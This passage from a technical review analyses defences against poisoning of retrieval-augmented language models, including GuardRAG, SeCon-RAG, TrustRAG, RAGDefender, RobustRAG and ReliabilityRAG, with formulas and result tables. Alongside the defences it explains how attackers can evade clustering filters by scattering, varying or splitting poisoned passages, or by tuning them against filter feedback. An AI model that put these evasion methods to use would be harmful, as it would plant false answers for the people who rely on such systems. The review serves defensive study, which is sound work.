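One of their examples asks what title a football statistics body gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", but five of the ten retrieved passages say "World's Best Defender". These five are between 0.32 and 0.36 from their nearest neighbours, while the other five are at least 0.61 from theirs. The threshold is therefore 0.49. The poisoned passages form one group, every other passage remains on its own, and the filter removes the group.

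A threshold that adapts to the question worked better than a fixed one. With five poisoned passages on NQ, fixed thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 removed 48%, 64% and 85% of them, while the adaptive threshold removed all of them. It also removed 6% of the clean passages, compared with 8% at a fixed threshold of 0.6.

A large gap can also make the threshold too high, so Jiao and colleagues set a limit of 0.702. This is 80% of the average distance between honest passages retrieved for 300 other questions. If the threshold exceeds the limit, GuardRAG sets the threshold to zero and merges nothing.

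In another of their examples, the outcome depends heavily on this cap. The question is which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five poisoned passages name Montgomery County, four honest ones support the correct answer, Lehigh County, and the tenth is an apartment listing. The largest gap is between the listing and everything else, which gives a threshold of 0.697, just under the cap. The nine passages about the town's location merge into one group, which GuardRAG removes. The model still answered correctly, although the listing doesn't name a county, so it probably relied on its own knowledge. If the listing had been about 0.01 farther from its nearest neighbour, the threshold would have exceeded the cap and the filter would have kept all ten passages.

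### Scoring the groups

GuardRAG considers only groups of at least three passages. It gives each group $C_i$ a suspicion score that multiplies relevance, size and compactness:

$$S_i=\cos(q,\mu_i)\cdot\log(\lvert C_i\rvert+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of the question, $\mu_i$ is the centre of group *i*, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of its members from that centre, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The filter removes the group with the highest score.

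In one attack on HotpotQA, the reported average distance between poisoned passages was 0.347, which would put five of them about 0.22 from their centre. If the cosine similarity between the centre and the question is 0.8, the group's score is 0.8 × 1.79 × 4.55, or about 6.5. Compactness affects the score most. Halving a group's spread doubles its score, while adding two members to a group of three raises it by only 29%. Relevance probably varies little, since the retriever has already selected passages close to the question.

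GuardRAG ranks groups by score but sets no minimum score. If only one group has three or more members, GuardRAG removes it whatever its score, as in the examples about Schmeichel and Macungie. The distance threshold and minimum group size then determine what is removed. If no group has at least three members, the filter removes nothing, so, unlike RAGDefender's clustering branch, it can leave a clean set intact. It can still remove clean passages that paraphrase one another.

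### Do poisoned passages really form one group?

Jiao and colleagues checked this for three attacks on three sets of questions, 900 cases in all. In 896 cases, the poisoned passages were closer to one another on average than to the honest ones. In 862 cases, or 96%, all the poisoned passages fell into a single cluster. This is good evidence about existing attacks, which were not designed to avoid GuardRAG, but weaker evidence about attacks that adapt to it.

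Even when poisoned passages fall into one cluster, that cluster can also contain honest passages. The Macungie question would count among the 862 cases, although its cluster included four honest passages. The overlap is more widespread on MS-MARCO, where passages from the original PoisonedRAG attack were at an average distance of 0.60 from honest ones, while honest passages were 0.68 from one another.

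Poisoned passages may stand out more or less sharply depending on the encoder and the choice of honest passages. Kim and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between poisoned passages on MS-MARCO and 0.309 between honest ones. The distances in GuardRAG's tests correspond to similarities of roughly 0.93 for poisoned passages and 0.77 for honest ones. A filter that easily separates the groups in the first case could have trouble in the second, where the gap is smaller.

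### GuardRAG's results by model

These are the results for the original PoisonedRAG passages, with five planted for each question. Each cell gives ASR and then accuracy:

| Model | HotpotQA | NQ | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% / 93% | 0% / 97% | 6% / 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% / 90% | 0% / 90% | 8% / 88% |
| GPT-4o | 8% / 84% | 0% / 86% | 2% / 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% / 88% | 0% / 86% | 4% / 88% |
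| Llama 2 13B | 6% / 88% | 2% / 86% | 8% / 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5% / 82% | 3% / 83% | 20% / 77% |

Without a defence, Llama 2 13B gave the attacker's answer on 77% to 87% of questions, depending on the data set, and GPT-4o did so on 23% to 40%. Jiao and colleagues report no undefended results for GPT-5, so its low ASR does not show how much the filter contributed. A stronger model may resist many of these passages without a filter.

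Against a version of PoisonedRAG that uses the retriever's internal parameters, average ASR was about 6% on HotpotQA and NQ but 16% on MS-MARCO. The filter removed 87% of the poisoned passages on MS-MARCO and at least 98% on the other two.

Under POISONCRAFT, an attack that adds optimised text to the planted passages, GPT-5 had an ASR of 13% and an accuracy of 99% on NQ. At least 12% of its replies must therefore have contained both the attacker's answer and the correct one. This result probably reflects the scoring method. Jiao and colleagues use the same string test as Zou and colleagues, which counts a reply as a successful attack even if it mentions the planted answer only to reject it.

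A separate test with Llama 2 13B and three poisoned passages per HotpotQA question shows what each part of GuardRAG contributes:

| Set-up | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 passages, no filter | 76% | 22% |
| 10 passages, no filter | 74% | 26% |
| 5 passages, clustering and removal | 8% | 60% |
| 10 passages, full GuardRAG | 3% | 86% |

The clustering stage accounts for most of the fall in ASR. Retrieving more passages mainly helps accuracy, which rises from 60% to 86%. A perfect filter leaves only two honest passages when five are retrieved, but seven when ten are retrieved. Retrieving more passages might also help TrustRAG at a poison rate of 80%, where its first stage can leave only one honest passage.

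The test kept the number of poisoned passages at three, so retrieving ten passages also reduced their share from 60% to 30%. An attacker could respond by planting more poisoned passages. These would probably form a larger group, which helps the filter, but they would also displace the clean passages that make the extra retrieval useful.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Jiao and colleagues compared their filter with TrustRAG or with the other group's. The tests used different encoders, models and numbers of poisoned passages, so the published percentages can't be used to rank the three methods.

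### Clustering before retrieval in SeCon-RAG

SeCon-RAG, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, moves the clustering to an earlier point. Its first stage divides the whole collection into clusters with k-means and flags every document that lies too close to the centre of its cluster. With *m(d)* as the embedding of a document and μ as the centre, it flags a document if

$$\text{sim}(m(d),\mu)>\tau_{\text{cluster}}$$

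Si and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.86 and 0.90. (Their main equation has the inequality the other way round, but their text and pseudocode agree on this version.)

This stage filters documents at storage, so it could protect every later question, but its clusters mean something different from clusters of retrieved passages. When five passages are retrieved for one question, three poisoned ones can dominate a cluster. In the NQ collection of about 2.7 million texts, a few poisoned ones are a tiny part of any large cluster. If k-means made 1,000 clusters, each would have about 2,700 documents on average, and five poisoned ones would hardly move the centre. A document close to the centre would then be typical of its topic, which is no sign of an attack. Isolating groups of five would take more than 500,000 clusters. Si and colleagues do not say how many clusters they used.

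Clustering alone could therefore flag many ordinary documents, and removing one would make it unavailable for every future question. Si and colleagues add a second filter to reduce this risk. A language model extracts the entities, the main point and the relations between entities from each document. For an article about a lost aircraft, these might include the plane, its pilots, and the fact that they flew it. The model then compares this structure with those of ten documents per data set that the researchers had checked by hand, and gives the document a score. The system removes a document only if both filters flag it.

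The examples raise doubts about what this score measures. The reference document describes a French biplane that disappeared in 1927. An honest text about the song "Can't Help Falling in Love" scored 2 on a scale where 10 is malicious, while a false text crediting Frank Sinatra with a recording of the song scored 8. Neither text had anything in common with the reference, so the difference in scores must have come from something else, most likely the model's own knowledge of the song or the emotional wording of the false text.

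It is also unclear whether the stage ran on whole collections. The scoring prompt has a language model judge whether a document could mislead someone about "the question", but no question exists when a system filters its collection in advance. Applying the prompt to every NQ text would take millions of calls to the model. The tests may have used a smaller set of documents after the question was known.

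Requiring both filters to agree protects honest documents, but it cannot catch more poisoned ones than either filter alone. On MS-MARCO at a poison rate of 100%, SeCon-RAG had an ASR of 7% with clustering alone, 6% with the entity filter alone, and 0% with both. Since the combination cannot remove more poison, the improvement may come from keeping more honest text or from differences between test runs. On HotpotQA the combination did slightly worse, with an ASR of 3.6% compared with 2% for each filter alone.

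Those tests included SeCon-RAG's second stage, which checks the retrieved documents for conflicts. Without that stage, ASR on HotpotQA at a poison rate of 100% was 56% for Mistral 12B, compared with 98% without any defence. TrustRAG's clustering stage alone kept ASR at or below 8% at the same poison rate, for every model and question set tested. The comparison is rough, because SeCon-RAG's 56% ASR was reported with an accuracy of 68%, so some replies must have been counted as both correct answers and successful attacks. Still, the difference is what we would expect if clustering is much less effective without a question to narrow down the documents.

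## Poisoned passages that are few or unlike one another

The clustering filters in TrustRAG, RAGDefender and GuardRAG all rely on poisoned passages forming a group. An attacker can try to avoid this by planting passages that differ from one another, or by planting only one or two. Both approaches weaken the filters, but varied passages can be harder to retrieve, and a lone passage has to outweigh all the clean ones.

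### Scattered passages on the circle

Suppose again that the five retrieved passages lie on a unit circle, but with the poisoned ones at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and the honest ones at 30 and 95. The best k-means split puts the passages at 0, 30 and 60 degrees in one group and those at 95 and 120 in the other. The second group is tighter, and it now holds one honest and one poisoned passage. Their cosine similarity is 0.91, above TrustRAG's threshold of 0.85, while the first group averages 0.74.

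If the filter removes the pair, the model receives two poisoned passages and one honest one, so the poisoned share rises from 60% to 67%. If the filter keeps the pair because its word overlap is low, all three poisoned passages reach the model. Depending on its starting point, k-means can also produce a slightly worse split, in which the tighter group holds the passages at 0 and 30 degrees. That group is mixed too, and removing it also leaves two poisoned passages and one honest one.

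RAGDefender would do even worse here. If the poisoned passages share most of the key words, it estimates that three passages are poisoned and selects the three most similar pairs, which are those at 95 and 120 degrees, 0 and 30 degrees, and 30 and 60 degrees. Both honest passages and the poisoned one at 120 degrees get the highest scores, so the filter removes them and leaves the model with only poisoned text. GuardRAG would keep all five passages, because only those at 95 and 120 degrees are close enough to merge under its adaptive threshold, and it ignores groups of two.

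Scattering the poisoned passages makes them harder to retrieve. If the question lies at 60 degrees, the poisoned passages at 0 and 120 have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with it, compared with 0.87 and 0.82 for the honest ones. In a large collection, other passages would probably push the poisoned ones out of the top five.

Real embeddings leave more room, because they have hundreds of dimensions. Let two passages *u* and *v* each have a cosine similarity of *c* with the question *q*. Each is then a mixture of *q* and some direction perpendicular to it, $r_u$ or $r_v$, and their similarity to each other is

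$$u\cdot v = c^2+(1-c^2)\,(r_u\cdot r_v)$$

If the perpendicular parts point in opposite directions, the similarity equals the earlier lower bound of $2c^2-1$. If they are unrelated, it is $c^2$, which is 0.81 for *c* = 0.9. Two passages can therefore both be close to the question while their similarity to each other falls below TrustRAG's cosine threshold, assuming that the filter and the retriever use similar embeddings. How dissimilar an attacker can make the passages depends on how they are written. Asserting the same answer tends to make their perpendicular parts more similar.

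### Varied passages against TrustRAG

Zhou and colleagues had a language model write poisoned passages that varied in meaning, reasoning and style. They describe no tuning of these passages against the filter, so the attacker in this test was fairly weak. The table compares the varied passages with the easier-to-find version of the original ones, with five injected per question and Mistral Nemo as the model:

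| Questions | Passages | Poisoned share before stage 1 | Poisoned share after stage 1 | ASR, stage 2 only | ASR, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Original | 100.0% | 0.0% | 27% | 4% |
| HotpotQA | Varied | 87.6% | 50.0% | 22% | 18% |
| NQ | Original | 95.8% | 1.0% | 28% | 1% |
| NQ | Varied | 29.2% | 22.0% | 12% | 8% |
| MS-MARCO | Original | 89.4% | 2.0% | 22% | 7% |
| MS-MARCO | Varied | 20.2% | 17.0% | 10% | 7% |

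On HotpotQA, stage 1 removed all of the original passages but left the varied ones making up half of the text. Adding stage 1 to stage 2, which compares the passages with the model's own knowledge, cut the ASR from 27% to 4% for the original passages but only from 22% to 18% for the varied ones, a difference that could be chance with about 100 questions. At poison rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, adding stage 1 changed the ASR for varied passages by 0, −2 and +4 points. Clustering therefore did little or nothing to protect the final answers from varied passages in this test, and stage 2 provided most of the remaining protection.

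In the table, the model gave the planted answer on 4% of HotpotQA questions even though none of the original passages survived stage 1. Some replies evidently contain that answer for other reasons, such as the model's own mistakes. The 7% ASR on MS-MARCO may be only slightly above this background rate.

On NQ, the attacker lost more at retrieval than at the filter. Varied passages filled only 29.2% of the retrieved places. Variety may not explain the whole drop, because the harder-to-find version of the original passages filled 48.0%. Stage 1 then reduced the varied passages to about one in five, about the same as with a single poisoned passage.

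On HotpotQA, even the harder-to-find version of the original passages filled 98.6% of the places. Variety probably hurt the attacker so little there because the retriever tends to find passages on the subject of these questions however they are written. The disadvantage of variety for the attacker therefore seems to depend heavily on the type of question.

### Does variety make passages less persuasive?

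Zhou and colleagues conclude that only passages that closely resemble one another can mislead the model, and that stage 1 catches those, while passages varied enough to get through stage 1 fail at stage 2. If this were true in general, the weakness of clustering against varied passages would matter little.

The results for stage 2 alone come closest to a test, because they don't involve clustering. With five passages injected per HotpotQA question, the ASR was 22% for varied passages and 27% for the original ones, so both kinds misled the model some of the time. The varied passages also took up less of the text, which could explain part of the gap. The gap was larger at lower poison rates. At rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, the ASR for varied passages was 15%, 14% and 10%, about half the 28%, 26% and 23% for the original ones.

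But variety itself doesn't seem to be the reason, because the varied passages also did worse when only one was injected. On HotpotQA, a single varied passage succeeded on 8% of questions, compared with 17% for a single original passage, even though the retriever found the varied one about 88% of the time. The varied passages seem to have been weaker individually, perhaps because the instructions that changed their style also made them less direct. A better writer might be able to vary the style without weakening the passages.

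There is also no clear reason why variety would make poisoned passages less persuasive. They can agree on the false answer and differ in everything else, as independent reports of a real event do. A reader would normally find five independent reports more convincing than five paraphrases of one report.

Zhou and colleagues also give no results for varied passages against an undefended model. A low ASR with stage 2 in place could mean either that the passages rarely mislead the model even without a defense, or that they would often mislead it if stage 2 didn't stop them. The claim that only similar passages can mislead a model requires the first explanation, but the published results don't show which is correct.

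The NQ results are inconclusive because the retriever returned so few of the varied passages. They also seem to contain an error. For stage 2 alone, accuracy and ASR are identical for both versions of the original passages at all five poison rates, although one version filled twice as many places as the other at the highest rate. One set of figures was probably copied from the other.

Against the complete system (the final column of the table), varying the passages when planting several raised the ASR from 4% to 18% on HotpotQA and from 1% to 8% on NQ, and made no difference on MS-MARCO. The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that variety reduces an attack's reach but can still be worthwhile for the attacker.

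### Attacks that target RAGDefender

Kim and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how RAGDefender works and tries to minimise the cosine similarity between the poisoned passages. On MS-MARCO, with two poisoned passages for every legitimate one, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 15%. For ordinary poisoned passages at the same ratio, the success rate with the filter averaged 7%, ranging from 4% to 10% depending on the model. The evasion attempt therefore roughly doubled the attacker's success rate, although most attacks still failed and Kim and colleagues describe the attempt as ineffective.

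The test is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against widely scattered passages, because its description omits the similarity that the attacker reached. If the attacker lowered the average similarity from the usual 0.976 to 0.90, the attack would meet its goal, but the poisoned passages would still be far more alike than the honest ones, which average 0.309. A reduction to 0.40 would be a much harder test.

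Changing the wording had less effect. Replacing words with synonyms, which targets the filter's count of shared words, gave an ASR of 12%. Paraphrasing with different sentence structures gave 8%, and a mixture of methods gave 13%. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker can't change the wording much, because poisoned passages have to keep certain key terms to stay close to the question. This seems plausible for names and places. For example, it would be hard to write about the capital of France without mentioning France or a word for capital.

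Another test used several groups of passages for the same question, with each group supporting a different false answer. For the capital of France, one group might name London, another New York and another Seoul. With ten poisoned passages for every clean one on NQ, the attack success rate was 99% without a defence and 18% with RAGDefender.

The filter's formulas suggest how some of these attacks could succeed. At this ratio, there are 50 poisoned passages and five honest ones. Suppose the poisoned ones form three groups of about 17. RAGDefender divides all the passages into two clusters, and one of the three groups could form a cluster by itself. If most passages share the key words, the filter would then estimate that 55 − 17 = 38 passages are poisoned. Removing 38 passages would leave at least 12 poisoned ones, more than twice the number of honest ones. If the split separated the honest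 passages from all the poisoned ones, the filter would reach the correct estimate of 50. The low ASR suggests that the filter usually comes closer to the second outcome.

It is unclear how much of the 18% comes from using several groups, because the ratio of poisoned to honest passages was also more extreme than in the main tests. On HotpotQA, raising this ratio was enough to defeat the filter. For Llama 7B, the attack success rate rose from 8% with equal numbers of poisoned and honest passages to 82% with 100 poisoned passages for every honest one. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary monitoring would be more likely to detect an attack on this scale. An attacker who uses several false answers also can no longer choose which one the model will give.

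The attackers in these tests knew how the filter worked, but the descriptions don't mention them using its output to improve the passages. Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

### Attacks that target GuardRAG

GuardRAG's main tests show that it works less well when poisoned passages are more spread out, even though none of the attacks tested aimed to spread them out. Spread can be measured as the average distance between poisoned passages divided by their average distance from honest ones. For POISONCRAFT, this ratio was about 0.3 on all three sets of questions, and GuardRAG removed 98% or 99% of the poisoned passages. For the version of PoisonedRAG that uses the retriever's internal parameters, the ratio on MS-MARCO was 0.83, and GuardRAG removed 87%.

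Jiao and colleagues then tested two attacks that did. Each used five poisoned passages per question, apparently on HotpotQA with Llama 2 13B, the default in their experiments:

| Attack | Poisoned passages removed | ASR, no defence | ASR, GuardRAG | Accuracy, GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in two groups, of three and two | 99% | 76% | 6% | 88% |
| Passages chosen with feedback from the filter | 72% | 77% | 23% | 64% |

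The split into three and two was meant to keep the poisoned passages from forming a single cluster. GuardRAG removes only one cluster per question, so a successful split would have let it remove at most three of the five poisoned passages, or 60%, but it removed 99%. If the retriever returned all five passages each time, the two groups stayed separate on at most about one question in 40, and the clustering algorithm must have merged them on the rest.

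This makes sense because GuardRAG places its threshold in the largest gap between nearest-neighbour distances. Every poisoned passage still has a close neighbour in its own group, so the gap usually falls between the poisoned passages and the more isolated honest ones. In the earlier example about Kasper Schmeichel's father, the threshold was 0.49, so two groups merge if the average distance between them is no more than that, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.88. Two groups that support the same false answer to the same question could easily be that close, even if they take different approaches. The attack therefore failed because its groups were too close together, and it provides little evidence about groups that are farther apart.

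The attack was more effective when the attacker could see how GuardRAG responded to different combinations of passages and select ones that were less concentrated but still easy to retrieve. At least three of the five reached the top ten on 93% of questions, so this selection reduced retrieval only slightly. ASR was 23%, nearly four times as high as for the split into two groups, and accuracy fell to 64%.

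For each question, the filter seems to have either caught the whole group of poisoned passages or missed almost all of it. It missed 28% of the poisoned passages overall. If these all belonged to 28% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on those at the undefended rate of 77%, ASR would be about 22%, close to the measured 23%. GuardRAG may therefore have given no protection on a substantial minority of questions, even though it removed 72% of poisoned passages on average.

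This is the most demanding of the tests described here, because the attacker could adapt to the filter's actual decisions. However, the attacker could only choose from a small pool of passages written in advance. Someone who could write new passages in response would probably do better, so 23% is best taken as a minimum for a determined attacker with this kind of access. Few attackers would have that access, since they would need to run the defender's filter or a good copy of it, but GuardRAG's method and the encoder it uses are both public.

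### When there is no group to find

A filter that looks for groups also needs a minimum number of poisoned passages to detect them. GuardRAG considers only groups of at least three passages, so it can remove one or two poisoned passages only if they happen to form a group with honest ones. Its main tests used three or five poisoned passages, so its reported ASR doesn't apply to fewer than three. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak to detect when the retriever returns only a few poisoned passages.

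Lowering the minimum to two would let GuardRAG remove a poisoned pair, but it could then also remove any two honest passages that agree closely. It still couldn't remove a single poisoned passage. TrustRAG's first stage has no stated minimum, but it removed a single poisoned passage on only about 2% of questions.

RAGDefender's clustering branch always removes something, so it can catch a lone poisoned passage if that passage belongs to one of the most similar pairs. Whether it does depends on the honest passages retrieved with it. Kim and colleagues report an ASR of 20% for Vicuna 7B, a small open model, with one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, the same as with equal numbers of poisoned and honest passages. They present this as a sign that the filter works with minimal poisoning, but they don't compare it with the ASR for one poisoned passage without the filter, so it is unclear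 how much the filter contributed.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo et al., 2026) argues that a realistic attack gets only a few poisoned passages into the top results, because getting many there and keeping them there is hard, especially when the retriever is a web search engine. If so, clustering filters work best against the attacks that are hardest to carry out. The argument is weaker for obscure subjects, where planted passages may have few honest pages to compete with.

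A single poisoned passage also succeeds less often when the model receives more honest text. Choudhary and colleagues put one poisoned passage among ten, most of them from Google Search. On NQ, PoisonedRAG passages succeeded against undefended models on only 5% to 11% of questions, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues retrieved five passages, and one injected passage succeeded against undefended models 39% to 73% of the time. The models and collections also differed, so the number of passages explains only part of the difference. On RealtimeQA, whose questions are about recent news, the same attack succeeded on 17% to 29% of questions even with ten passages.

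### Detecting a single passage by its influence

Choudhary and colleagues look for a different sign of poisoning, one that doesn't depend on the poisoned passages forming a group. They reason that one false passage can override nine accurate ones only if it has an unusually large influence on the answer. Their rough measure of influence is attention weights, the numbers in a language model that determine how strongly each word it produces draws on each earlier word.

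Their filter adds up the attention that the answer pays to each passage, often counting only the five or ten words that receive the most. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention from word *i* of the answer to word *j* of the input, and $T_t$ contains the words counted in passage *t*, then the passage's share of attention is

$$a_t=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j\in T_t}A_{ij}}{\sum_{s=1}^{k}\sum_i\sum_{j\in T_s}A_{ij}}$$

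If ten passages were equally influential, each would have a 10% share. The filter calculates the variance of the shares and removes the passage with the largest share if the variance exceeds a threshold, which was 26.2 with shares in percent. If one passage has 28% and the other nine have 8% each, the variance is 36, so the filter removes the passage with 28%. If one has 19% and the others have 9% each, the variance is 9 and all ten stay. In the main tests, the filter could remove only one passage, because it was set up for at most a tenth of the passages to be poisoned.

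For Mistral 7B on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) from 30% to between 8% and 10%, depending on how many words the filter counted. Accuracy under attack rose from 62% to at least 70%. The filter helped a small version of DeepSeek-R1 less consistently. On the ordinary RealtimeQA questions, the ASR against this model was 17% without the filter and between 9% and 20% with it.

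Choudhary and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that tries to produce the false answer while keeping attention evenly spread. It succeeded on up to 35% of questions. Each test had only 20 questions per data set, so 35% is about seven successes, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. The attack required access to the model's internals and the exact honest passages, and took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per question. It therefore gives a rough limit on what the filter can resist, and few real attackers could carry it out.

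The dilemma that Zhou and colleagues proposed is more convincing here. An attacker with several passages can vary them and still have them support the same answer. A lone passage has to change the answer by itself, and reducing its influence makes that harder. Choudhary and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, although they accept that attention only approximates influence and that an attacker might find a way to evade it.

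Their method also assumes that most of the retrieved passages are honest and that at least two of them support the correct answer. If only one honest passage contains the answer, it may attract as much attention as the poisoned one, and the filter could remove it instead. This situation may be common, and Kim and colleagues set up their NQ tests this way. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that when one passage supports the correct answer and another supports a false one, a defence can't identify the correct one without an outside source of truth.

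## Comparing passages with one another: voting and contradiction checks

Poisoned passages can differ in wording, style and embedding, but they must support the same false answer to reinforce one another. Some defences therefore compare the answers the model draws from the passages and ignore how similar the passages are. RobustRAG counts those answers, and ReliabilityRAG looks for contradictions between them. Both favour the answer with the most support, whereas a clustering filter treats close agreement as a warning sign.

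### Answering from one passage at a time

In ordinary RAG, all the passages share one prompt, so a single poisoned passage can change how the model interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question separately from each passage, so a poisoned passage can spoil only one answer. If a passage doesn't help, the model replies "I don't know".

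The system can also put several neighbouring passages in each group. This gives the model more context for each answer, but a poisoned passage can then affect a larger share of the answers. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, so one poisoned passage can affect a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG simply outputs the choice with the most votes. Free text is harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways around this:

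- Keyword aggregation extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and drops the rare ones. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages. Each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word.
- Decoding aggregation works while the model is writing. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the model makes a separate prediction from each passage, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities. No passage can add more than 1 to a token's total. In long texts, if the leading token is not far enough ahead, RobustRAG uses the token that the model would choose without any passages.

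### When the right answer is certain to win

Xiang and colleagues can prove for some questions that no attack of a given size will succeed. They call this certifiable robustness. For a question with a known set of honest top-k passages, suppose an attacker injects k′ passages. The defence is τ-robust on that question if

$$M(r',a)\ge\tau\quad\text{for every } r'\in\mathcal{R}'$$

Here *M* scores a response against the correct answer *a*, and $\mathcal{R}'$ contains every response the attacker could cause with k′ passages of any content in any position. If *M* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a τ of 1 means the answer will be correct whatever the attacker writes. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model, the collection and the question, but it doesn't cover attacks with more than k′ passages. Computing τ requires the correct answer and the clean passages,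 so it is useful for evaluating the defence in advance but not for checking whether a particular reply is safe.

The condition is easiest to derive for voting. The k′ injected passages push the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones out of the top-k, which leaves k − k′ honest passages. Among these, let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up. The attacker cannot take votes away from the leader, and each poisoned passage adds at most one vote to a rival. The leading answer therefore always wins if

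$$v_1 > v_2 + k'$$

If no honest passage supports a wrong answer, $v_2$ is zero, so the passages that support the right answer need only outnumber the poisoned ones. Passages that don't answer the question have no effect.

Suppose that three of ten passages support the right answer, five don't answer the question, and two are poisoned. The right answer wins by three votes to two, and it would win whatever the two poisoned passages contained. If two more poisoned passages replace two of those that don't answer the question, the attacker's answer wins by four votes to three. Only 40% of the passages are then poisoned, but they are a majority of the seven that give an answer.

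Three supporting passages in ten is realistic. Zhou and colleagues cite a matching estimate from Astute RAG, another defence, that roughly 70% of retrieved passages don't directly contain the answer. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) measured the share in Google Search results. The correct answer appeared word for word in 31% of passages for NQ, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. At 19%, ten passages include about two that support the right answer, enough to outvote one poisoned passage but not two. If the system retrieves only five passages, even a 30% share leaves one or two supporting passages, and a single poisoned one can force a tie. These are averages, so some questions will have no supporting passages.

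### Keywords give less protection than votes

With the settings that Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, keyword aggregation would not settle the example with three supporting and two poisoned passages. It keeps every keyword whose count is at least

$$\min(0.2\,n,\;3)$$

where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". Five passages give an answer in the example, so the threshold is 1 and the keywords from the poisoned passages survive. The final prompt lists the surviving keywords alphabetically without their counts, so the model can't see that the right answer had more support.

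If all ten passages gave an answer, the threshold would be 2, and two poisoned passages with the same keyword would still meet it. At these settings, the keyword filter can exclude a false answer only if that answer comes from a single passage and at least six passages give an answer.

The certification procedure, as printed, tries the combinations of keywords that could survive and records the worst result. It considers only keywords found in the honest answers, so the proof is valid only when a completely new keyword could not reach the threshold. An implementation has to treat all other cases as failures.

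### Certified accuracy and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues ran their main tests with one poisoned passage among ten. With keyword aggregation, Mistral 7B answered 71% of RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, and they certified 38%, meaning that no single injected passage could make the answer wrong on those questions. On NQ, the figures were 61% and 26%. Voting reached 81% accuracy on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, with 71% certified. When half of the passages were poisoned, certified accuracy fell to zero.

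Accuracy on the ordinary RealtimeQA questions was 72% under the attacks tested, compared with the certified 38%. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two. A stronger attack might reduce accuracy further, but the certified figure may be too low because the certification counts a question as a failure if there are too many combinations of keywords to check.

Zhou and colleagues tested RobustRAG with five retrieved passages and one poisoned passage injected per question. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 27% on NQ and from 70% to 19% on MS-MARCO, but only from 81% to 50% on HotpotQA. The method suits HotpotQA poorly because the questions need facts from several passages, so there may be no clean passage that supports the right answer alone, while a poisoned passage can simply state the false one. Xiang and colleagues limited their own tests to questions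 that one passage can answer, and suggested splitting the others into simpler questions.

### Finding the largest consistent set

ReliabilityRAG also starts by having the model answer from each passage alone and drops the passages that produce "I don't know". It then compares every pair of answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one statement supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. If the NLI model puts the probability of contradiction at 50% or more, the two passages count as contradictory.

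The filter then looks for the largest set of passages in which no two contradict each other. This is called a maximum independent set in a graph where each point is a passage and a line joins each contradictory pair. For 20 passages, there are about a million possible sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. The model then answers from the selected passages together, so it has their full text instead of a list of keywords.

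In the example with three supporting passages and two poisoned ones, the five silent passages drop out first. Each supporting passage contradicts both poisoned ones, so the graph has six lines, and the largest consistent set is the three supporting passages. If there are four poisoned passages instead of two, they form the largest consistent set. A vote gives the same results.

When two sets are equally large, ReliabilityRAG picks the one containing the passage that ranks highest in the search results. If both contain that passage, it compares their next-highest-ranked passages. For example, if three supporting passages rank second, third and fourth, and three poisoned ones rank first, ninth and tenth, ReliabilityRAG picks the poisoned set because it contains the top-ranked passage.

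### What the proofs assume

Shen and colleagues prove that if the NLI model makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the selected set contains exactly the honest passages. The honest passages form a consistent set of size k − k′. Any consistent set that includes a poisoned passage must exclude every honest one, so it has at most k′ members and is smaller. Here k counts only passages relevant to the question, so in the worked example the condition is that fewer than half of five passages are poisoned, not of ten.

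They also prove a result for an imperfect NLI model. Let *m* be the number of honest passages, $\epsilon_1$ the chance that the model wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and $\epsilon_2$ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a poisoned answer. If at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned and

$$\epsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad \epsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

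for constants μ between 0 and ½ and δ between 0 and 1, the risk of selecting a poisoned passage shrinks exponentially as k grows, once k is large enough. With eight honest passages, two poisoned ones and μ = ¼, $\epsilon_1$ must be below about 3% and $\epsilon_2$ below 23%. The limit on false contradictions becomes stricter as the number of honest passages grows.

The NLI model used in the tests was 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. These scores cover all three of its labels, so they don't directly give $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and they don't show that the conditions hold.

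To test small sets of passages, Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with 5% false contradictions and either 20% or 40% missed contradictions. The selected set almost never included a poisoned passage unless more than about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were poisoned.

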